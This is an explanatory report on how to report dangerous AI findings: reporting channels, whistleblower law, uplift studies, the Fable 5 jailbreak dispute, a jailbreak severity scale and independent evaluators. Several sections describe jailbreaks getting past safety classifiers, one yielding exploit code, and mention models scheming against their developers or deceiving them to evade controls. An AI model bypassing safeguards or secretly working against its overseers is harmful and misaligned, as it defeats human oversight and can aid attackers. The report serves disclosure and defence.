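The proposal is weakest on what developers should report. Many of the experts said independently that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. O'Brien's team warn that developers might then report too much, to protect themselves from liability, and overwhelm the coordinator. Developers might also report too little if they feared that the law wouldn't protect a report. The team assume that better tests will eventually solve part of this problem, and don't try to design them.

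### What the US government has built since

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the reporting duty that the proposal was meant to strengthen. The nearest thing to the proposed coordinator is a clearinghouse that covers only software vulnerabilities. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed CISA and the Treasury to set it up because AI was finding so many vulnerabilities. The White House announced it in July under the name Gold Eagle.

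Jamison (2026), in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, describes software CISA released in August that takes in reports, helps check them and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's requirements become cases in VINCE, which also receives reports from FLARE-AI. Carnegie Mellon describes VINCE as CERT/CC's platform, whereas GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* describes it as CISA's. The difference matters little to someone reporting a software flaw, since both routes lead to the same case system.

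Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but doesn't order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The administration also didn't say at the launch how it would protect the sensitive data it collected. A store of unpatched vulnerabilities would be valuable to any attacker who got into it.

Companies may be reluctant to contribute for legal reasons. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research that there was little detail about how the law would protect firms that report voluntarily. He expected firms to hesitate most to report vulnerabilities that have no fix. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government's promises were overblown, but they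 expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle has a role in handling reports of security flaws that AI systems find in software such as web servers, but it has no comparable role for a report that a model can help design a pathogen.

### Official contacts for AI dangers

Two government bodies have the expertise to assess such a report: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, and the AI Security Institute, part of the UK's science ministry. Both test models in cooperation with developers, and both have reported weaknesses in OpenAI's products that the company then addressed.

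They are research and testing bodies, though, and neither runs a public reporting service like CERT/CC's or appears among the 12 systems in Longpre's survey. A member of the public can write to their general contact addresses but shouldn't count on a case number or a reply by any particular date. The first message should say in a short paragraph what kind of danger it is, which model is involved and how the writer checked it, then ask for a named contact and a secure way to send more. If nobody answers, CERT/CC or an independent evaluator may be able to make an introduction.

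The European Union's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 it opened an online whistleblower tool for people who work for or with a model's provider and suspect a breach of the Act. They can report in any official EU language and stay anonymous, even when answering follow-up questions. A company that hides a serious incident may be breaching the Act, but a jailbreak is not a breach in itself. Outsiders who suspect a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority in their own country.

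California has the clearest public route, but it covers the fewest findings. Its 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of "critical safety incidents" from the public as well as from developers. The law recognises four kinds:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm;
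- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

A developer has 15 days to report such an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most people who discover a problem won't have a reportable incident. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, and employees are most likely to see the fourth, which doesn't.

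SB 53 also contains a small part of what O'Brien's team wanted. The largest developers must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally. This gives one government office some early warning about capabilities, but only in summary form and without a supporting network of defenders.

### Protection for employees

Employees often have better evidence than outsiders, and can lose their jobs for sharing it. SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

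The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It probably doesn't cover contractors, or an engineer in another department who happens to notice a problem. To be protected, a covered employee must report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or the Office of Emergency Services, so an employee who reports an incident to that office should consider telling the attorney general too. Other employees in California can rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report a suspected violation of law to a government agency.

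The largest developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, and must tell them every month what it is doing about the report.

European protection covers more people. The EU's whistleblower directive applies to contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. An NDA can't override these rights. Whistleblowers may go straight to the authorities, but those who go public are protected only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

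UK law protects workers who tell their employer about a danger to health or safety. It also protects workers who report the danger to a regulator on an official list, but under stricter conditions. Anyone planning to report to the AI Security Institute should first check whether it is on that list.

NDAs have limits in the United States too. Under a 2016 federal law, nobody is liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This helps an employee who thinks the company has broken SB 53, but is little help to one who has found a danger that breaks no law.

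These laws mostly protect people who learned about a danger through their work. A hobbyist who finds the same danger by breaking a chatbot's usage policy has to rely on the developer's safe harbour, if there is one. Employees should see a lawyer before they copy any documents, because the right to report a danger doesn't always cover taking files.

### Whom to contact first

The second contact in this table is for cases where the first doesn't answer or can't solve the problem alone. Anyone with evidence that a particular person is planning an attack should call the police before doing anything else.

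| Finding | First contact | Second contact | What not to send |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak of one company's model | The developer's channel for jailbreaks | CERT/CC | Full harmful answers, or the working prompt by ordinary email |
| Jailbreak that works on several models | Every developer known to be affected, on the same day | CERT/CC | The working prompt to anyone who doesn't have to fix it |
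| Safeguard failure in a model with public weights | The developer and the site hosting the files | CERT/CC | Instructions for removing the safeguards |
| Model that gives real help with biological or chemical weapons | The developer | CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute | The recipe, genetic sequence or laboratory protocol in a first message |
| Software vulnerability found with AI | The software's maker | CERT/CC, or CISA if attackers are already exploiting it | Other people's data, or attack code to a public list |
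| Weakness in a widely used cipher | The body responsible for the standard | CERT/CC | The method to strangers, even experts, before they agree to keep it confidential |
| AI-generated sexual images of children | A national child-protection hotline | The developer, in words only | Any image, unless the hotline gives instructions for sending it |
| Harm that has already happened | The developer | The AI Incident Database if the harm is public; California's Office of Emergency Services if it meets the state's definition | Victims' names or private conversations |
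| Employee's evidence that a developer is hiding a danger | A lawyer | California's attorney general or the EU AI Office, depending on which law applies | Model weights, or confidential files unrelated to the danger |

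## Judging severity, and the dispute over Claude Fable 5

Whoever receives a report of a dangerous finding has to decide how urgent it is. The model's answer, usually the most striking part of the report, is a poor guide to urgency. In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was, and the public lost access to Anthropic's newest model for nearly three weeks.

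### Why an alarming answer proves little

A model that explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium may be repeating a textbook, and even a correct explanation may be useless to someone who has never worked in a laboratory. Specialists therefore try to judge uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the tools already available.

Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability *p*₀ using existing tools, and with probability *p*₁ using those tools and the jailbroken model. If *n* people try, the model adds about *n*(*p*₁ − *p*₀) successful attacks. With 1,000 attackers, a rise from 1% to 3% adds 20. Researchers often report the ratio *p*₁/*p*₀ instead, which is 3 here. The ratio can mislead on its own, because a rise from one in a million to three in a million has the same ratio but adds almost no successful attacks among 1,000 attackers.

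The result also depends on what counts as an existing tool. The baseline, *p*₀, could describe an attacker with a search engine, or one with a search engine and every other AI model on the market. The same jailbreak can give large uplift over a search engine but none over a rival's chatbot.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give the model to some people but not others and compare what each group can do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, did this with 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to have access to the internet alone. From June to August 2025, the participants attended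 up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory.

Together, the five tasks resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial isn't known to cause disease. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how well their safeguards worked.

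Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished the three core tasks, a difference so small that it could easily be chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, and succeeded about six days sooner. They also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

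AI models had already outscored experts on written biology tests, so many people expected the AI group to do better. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of that group would finish the core tasks. For one task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and reagents, errors that a novice is unlikely to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

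A fluent protocol is therefore weak evidence of danger, because these participants could ask for as many protocols as they liked for eight weeks and nearly all of them still failed.

To guard against bias, the team registered the main outcome in advance and had the samples assessed by staff who didn't know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a seat on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

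The bigger problem is that so few people succeeded. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but the trial could have missed a moderate one. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial did not test whether AI helps people obtain one.

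The trial is even weaker evidence about later models. The newest models available were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived in the trial's last weeks and were more than a year old by December 2026. Newer models might not make the errors that held participants back, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology tools that already make fewer. Users also get better at prompting models. The team warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

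A new trial could measure what 2026 models add, but nobody can run an eight-week experiment each time a jailbreak report arrives. Severity is quicker to check in cybersecurity, where staff can give the same program to another model and see whether it finds the same vulnerability. Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 relied on such a test.

### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

The fullest account of the case comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. On 9 June 2026, it released two versions of the same model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Anthropic described it as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled humans, at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers meant to block dangerous cyber requests. Before the release, government and private testers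 had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners, found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report.

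On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everybody. On 26 June, the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable 5 began returning the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

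### What the two sides disagreed about

The government cited national security, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the government's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Officials also claimed that Anthropic had refused to act. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article by a security practitioner, explains the worry that a leading model is dangerous in the wrong hands if anyone can jailbreak it into producing attack tools.

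Fable 5 had the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking skills. Even if the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were minor, officials could reasonably fear that a technique which had bypassed the safeguards for an easy task would, with more work, bypass them for a hard one.

Anthropic replied that the technique had unlocked no special capabilities. Its staff gave the same material to weaker models, and several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model they tested could reproduce the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. The technique gave almost no uplift over tools already on the market.

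Anthropic explains this with what it calls a safety margin. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. A prompt that gets past the classifiers may therefore unlock only requests within this margin, and Anthropic calls that a minor jailbreak. Narrow harmful jailbreaks, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal jailbreaks are worse. Anthropic classed Amazon's technique as minor. A wider margin leaves more room for harmless bypasses, so counting jailbreaks is a poor way to compare the safety of two models.

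The company also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no developer could release anything. Resilient Cyber cites some support for this argument from inside the government. In June, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence about what else their technique could do. A better test would apply the technique to problems that Mythos 5 can solve and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 still failed, the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic says the technique exposed no hacking skill unique to Mythos, but it published no success rates and didn't describe any such test.

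The exploit code also fits badly with Anthropic's description of the episode as routine defensive work. A list of cyber activities that Anthropic published a few days later classes exploit development as a high-risk activity that Fable 5 should block. The statement of 12 June mentioned only the discovery of minor, already known vulnerabilities. Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code in its account of 30 June.

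The claim that Anthropic refused to act may come from the same disagreement about severity. On 12 June, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible narrow jailbreak, and nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. A company that thinks a finding is harmless is unlikely to treat it as an emergency, and officials who think it is dangerous may call that a refusal.

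Anthropic was probably right, on the published evidence, that this finding was minor, though most of that evidence came from Anthropic. The order was also a blunt response. It targeted foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak, and it took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend software.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the technique, which it says works in "over 99% of cases" (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Resilient Cyber says that CAISI verified that figure. Anthropic's post says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so fixing a flaw that Anthropic considered nearly harmless has inconvenienced Fable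 5's users.

A pseudonymous researcher claimed in a public post to have jailbroken Fable 5. This was separate from Amazon's report, which reached the government privately. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak. In its view, a true jailbreak has to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Persuading the model to continue after it has refused doesn't switch off the classifiers, which are separate systems.

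That definition is narrower than the usual one, under which any bypass of a trained refusal is a jailbreak. It also confuses whether someone got past a safeguard with how much harm that could do. A discoverer who is told that a finding "isn't a jailbreak" should ask whether the developer means that no safeguard was bypassed or that the bypass could do too little harm to count.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

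Part of the trouble in June was that nobody had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. While the controls were still in force, the think tank CNAS (2026) argued that the US government needed a regular process for collecting jailbreak reports, assessing their severity and choosing a proportionate response. For nearly two decades, software security has had a common measure, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10.

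In early July, Anthropic published a draft equivalent for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It had worked on the draft with its Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four measures:

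| Measure | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same | The output is as good as an expert's, or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
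| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public, or almost anyone could find it |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation concern different skills. A jailbreak scores lower on capability gain if only a hacking expert could tell which of its outputs work. Ease of weaponisation measures how much skill with AI models someone needs to get the jailbreak to work.

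The assessor combines the scores in three steps:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop there, because the finding is CJS-0 whatever its other scores would have been.
2. Otherwise, add the four scores and convert the total into a level.
3. Treat that level as a minimum. The assessor may raise it if the sum understates the danger, but may not lower it.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's example ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. The rating is CJS-0 for a harmless demonstration of a database attack like those in common tutorials.

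The sum is a rough guide because a high score on one measure can make up for a low score on another. Suppose every measure runs from 0 to 4. A public trick that gives slight help with many attacks could score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret, laborious technique that finds one devastating flaw could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4, although it might be far more dangerous. The third step exists partly for such cases. Anthropic says that an assessor may raise the level if a jailbreak reveals a new, critical vulnerability in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The assessor may also raise it if the jailbreak can't be blocked quickly.

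### One flaw, two ratings

Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a real flaw that became public in December 2021, to show how a rating depends on when it is made. The flaw was in Log4j, a component that a huge number of programs used to keep their logs, and it let outsiders run their own code on other people's servers.

If somebody had jailbroken an AI model just before then and used it to find Log4Shell, the capability gain would have been very high, because no other tool could have found the flaw. An assessor could have raised the rating to critical even if the technique had worked on nothing else, because the rule for raising scores covers exactly this sort of vulnerability.

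The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell and any attacker can read about it, so the model would add no capability and the assessor would stop at the first step. The rating differs because the attacker's other tools have improved, even though the model does the same thing in both cases.

Amazon's finding would probably have got the same treatment. If Anthropic's tests correctly showed that weaker models could do everything in the report, the finding's capability gain was zero and none of its other features would have counted. The scale therefore turns Anthropic's June defence into a general rule.

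For this reason, anyone reporting a cyber jailbreak should include a comparison with other models. If an older or rival model answers the same mild test request without a jailbreak, the finding is probably minor. If several other models can't fulfill the request, the developer has a reason to read that report first. Anthropic says it will start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity.

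A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability while a trusted reporter keeps it secret, and the maximum once it is public. This is reasonable as a measure of present danger, because secrecy makes an attack less likely. But it also means that reporters who keep their findings secret get lower severity ratings for them, so a developer that handles reports in order of severity may get to theirs later.

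### Problems with the scale

Companies that sell AI models drafted the scale that will determine how seriously they take criticism of those models. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own scoring system. It would prefer a neutral body such as OWASP, a software security non-profit that is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author acknowledges helping to found that project, whose founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. In November, Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a similar rating system, which considers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. More companies may use a rating from the Forum, but it would still come from the industry.

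The rule against lowering a level partly protects against a developer that wants to play down a finding. But it applies only to the total, and the four scores that make up the total are judgements. A developer that scores the capability gain as zero never reaches the total, so an outside check matters most at that first step.

The moving baseline is useful for deciding whether to suspend a model. If attackers can already get the same help from GPT-5.5, suspending Fable 5 achieves little, and a rating of zero correctly reflects that. But the rating doesn't measure whether AI as a whole is becoming more dangerous. If each of ten successive models makes an attack 10% more likely to succeed than the model before it did, no single release looks alarming, yet by the tenth the attack is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as it was at the start. Assessors could catch this increase by also scoring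 each finding against the tools that existed on a fixed date.

The baseline can also rise because a competitor is careless. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which FAR.AI found that the safeguards of four leading models varied widely, and broke two of them for under $300 each. If a skill counts as "widely available" once anyone can cheaply jailbreak one model that has it, the weakest safeguards in the industry lower the severity of jailbreaks of all other models. Models that anyone can download have the same effect once they are as capable as closed ones.

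The draft also leaves out where the model is running. The same jailbreak technique might make a shopping assistant write something embarrassing or make an agent that controls a company's servers shut them down. Resilient Cyber warns that CVSS had a similar gap. US government agencies used its scores to set repair deadlines, although the scores didn't show whether anyone was exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine was exposed to attack. CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a decision process called SSVC. A CJS level helps a developer decide which report to read first, but a company that uses the model still has to work out what a jailbreak could do to its own systems.

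Finally, the scale covers only cyberattacks, and extending it to biology would be hard. In hacking, an assessor can measure capability gain by giving another model the same code and checking whether its exploit works. There is no equally quick test for a laboratory protocol. Deciding what is "already available" is also harder. Everyone in Hong's trial could look up laboratory methods online, yet 93% of the group without AI failed at the core tasks. Patient help with public information might therefore give a novice more uplift than a secret would, and comparing two models' answers side by side would not reveal this. A biological scale would need evidence of what people can do with the answers.

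## What independent evaluators add, and where they fall short

A developer that rates the severity of a jailbreak of its own model has a stake in the rating, and the discoverer seldom has the means to check it. Independent evaluators, organisations that test AI systems for danger and that no developer controls, might be able to. There are only a few of them, and most specialise in one kind of danger.

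### Five evaluators and what they know

- METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, tests what AI agents can do without human help. It pays particular attention to whether they could speed up AI research or escape their developer's control.
- Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it. According to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, its staff found in 2024 that several leading models could scheme when strongly nudged towards a goal.
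- Transluce, another non-profit, studies how models behave, including whether they manipulate people, endanger children or go rogue when they work as agents. It also investigates incidents.
- SecureBio tests whether models can help with dangerous biology and how well their safeguards prevent it.
- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests capabilities and safeguards alike. It found the weaknesses in the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent.

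These specialities roughly match what developers want from outsiders. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of the model's ability to hack, plan laboratory work, and work alone for long periods, and of its tendency to scheme or deceive.

Most evaluators are not set up to take reports from strangers. None of these five appears among the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared. Transluce lists a general email address on its website, and its disclosure policy covers flaws that its own staff discover. A discoverer should choose an evaluator by its speciality and leave the working details out of the first message. If nobody answers within a few days, CERT/CC is a better choice, because handling reports is its job.

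### What an evaluator can do with a report

If SecureBio agreed to look at a jailbreak that made a chatbot explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium, its staff would probably start by reproducing the answer. Its biologists could then check it for a wrong temperature or a missing step that would ruin the culture.

Independent evaluators may also have a version of the model that the public can't use. SecureBio asks developers for copies without safety filters or safety training, to see what a model could do if its safeguards failed. If such a copy also gives useless instructions, the jailbreak has exposed a broken safeguard but little dangerous capability. If the copy gives excellent instructions, a better jailbreak might get them too, and the developer should hear about it quickly.

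The evaluator can try the same prompt on other companies' models. This shows who else needs a warning and provides the comparison that a severity scale like Anthropic's depends on. The evaluator can then take the result to someone who will act on it. An evaluator that has spent months testing a company's models probably knows which team runs the filters, whereas a stranger has only a general email address.

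Before sending any details, the discoverer should ask whom the evaluator will tell, since its contract may require it to inform the developer. The contract may also limit the evaluator's access to questions agreed in advance, which could exclude an outsider's finding. The discoverer should also get written confirmation that they remain free to report the finding elsewhere.

### Why a developer's own verdict is not enough

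At a workshop on the subject held by Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence complained that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury said this can bias the results and makes them hard to apply outside the test setting.

METR has twice found that Anthropic presented its evidence too favorably. Both cases concern the risk that AI will take over AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's control. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk.

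The other case, Anthropic's August risk report, is more telling. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the actual speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

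Both descriptions are true of 1.97, but they leave a reader with different impressions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion in the February case, so neither case involved a hidden catastrophe. But someone whose finding falls just below a threshold should expect the developer to describe it in the same way.

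### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' independence took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain polluting plants had to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement for two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

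They took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant no longer paid them.
- Another team returned to some of the plants and measured again.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other 240 plants kept the old system, and the researchers had independent teams measure emissions there too. Auditors reported that 7% of these plants broke the limit for particles in the air. The true figure was 59%, so the auditors missed nearly nine in ten violators. Many of the auditors' readings fell just under the legal limit.

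Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules and reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that incentives mattered more than the auditors' own honesty. Plants under the new rules also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most.

An AI developer usually chooses its own evaluator and may deny further access to one that annoys it. This gives even an evaluator that takes no money from the developer a reason to be lenient, because it has much less to publish without access.

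In other respects the experiment applies poorly to AI. A second team can measure the same chimney and get about the same reading, but two honest evaluators can disagree about whether a model is scheming. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a regulator that could punish them, while AI has a handful of leading developers and a few specialised evaluators. Random assignment might therefore send biologists to test a model's hacking abilities. And because the researchers changed several rules at once, they couldn't tell how much each change contributed.

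Central payment and repeat measurements would be the easiest parts of the Gujarat experiment to copy. Developers could pay into a common fund that they don't control, and a second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the first one's tests. Nobody has tested either measure in a similar experiment on AI, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### What makes an evaluator independent

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains how it applies the standard to access, money and publication.

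SecureBio tests model versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools and safeguards, and also asks for unfiltered copies. It publishes which versions it had. If it thinks its access was too limited to judge something, it says so in its report.

SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test and sometimes takes no payment, and it discloses which. It never accepts payment that depends on the result. By the Gujarat researchers' reasoning, this still leaves a weakness, because a company that dislikes the result can hire someone else next time.

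SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own report. Developers see the report before publication and can flag confidential business information for removal, but they can't have a result removed just because it makes them look bad. SecureBio also withholds biological details that would be dangerous to spread. Whenever it cuts something, it tells readers whether the cut affects its conclusions.

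To guard against developers training models specifically to pass its tests, SecureBio keeps some tasks entirely private and compares models' scores on these with their scores on its other tasks. A model that does much better on the tasks other people have seen may have learned the answers. SecureBio also gives companies only summary scores, so they can't target particular questions.

AEF-1 can't force a developer to give evaluators access, and evaluators that adopt it mostly attest to their own compliance. It is useful to a discoverer mainly as a list of questions to ask an evaluator. If an evaluator won't disclose who paid for a test, what access it had or who could edit its report, the discoverer has good reason to choose a different one.

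### Inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Until recently, evaluators mostly worked from outside AI companies and had only a short time with a nearly finished model. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six people equipment, desks and the use of its internal tools. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish all its evidence about risk because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish their conclusions. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants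 s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) points out that Anthropic can demand some redactions but can't veto the conclusions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, goes through their tasks:

- Apollo Research will check whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. Within that run, METR sets its own priorities.
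- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

The terms differ more than the word "embedded" suggests. The redaction terms for METR are those that applied to its November report on Anthropic.

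| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
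| What the evaluator may reveal about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions | Whether they affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication, under the terms in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already asked for time to fix problems before anyone published them. A delay is reasonable for a jailbreak that strangers could copy, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's own tests are poor, because nobody can use that finding in an attack.

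Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's limits. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. If it found something dangerous in one, it could tell OpenAI and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report. The public would have to wait until OpenAI released the model or chose to disclose the finding.

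Transluce also acknowledges that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Critics made the same point about the whole programme. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

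Apollo's rules on talking to employees make its assessors a poor choice for a confidential tip from someone inside OpenAI who has found something dangerous. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way, though Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These rules may stop rumours from being published.

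*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Without that right, readers could not tell whether restrictions had affected Apollo's results.

### A verdict without its evidence

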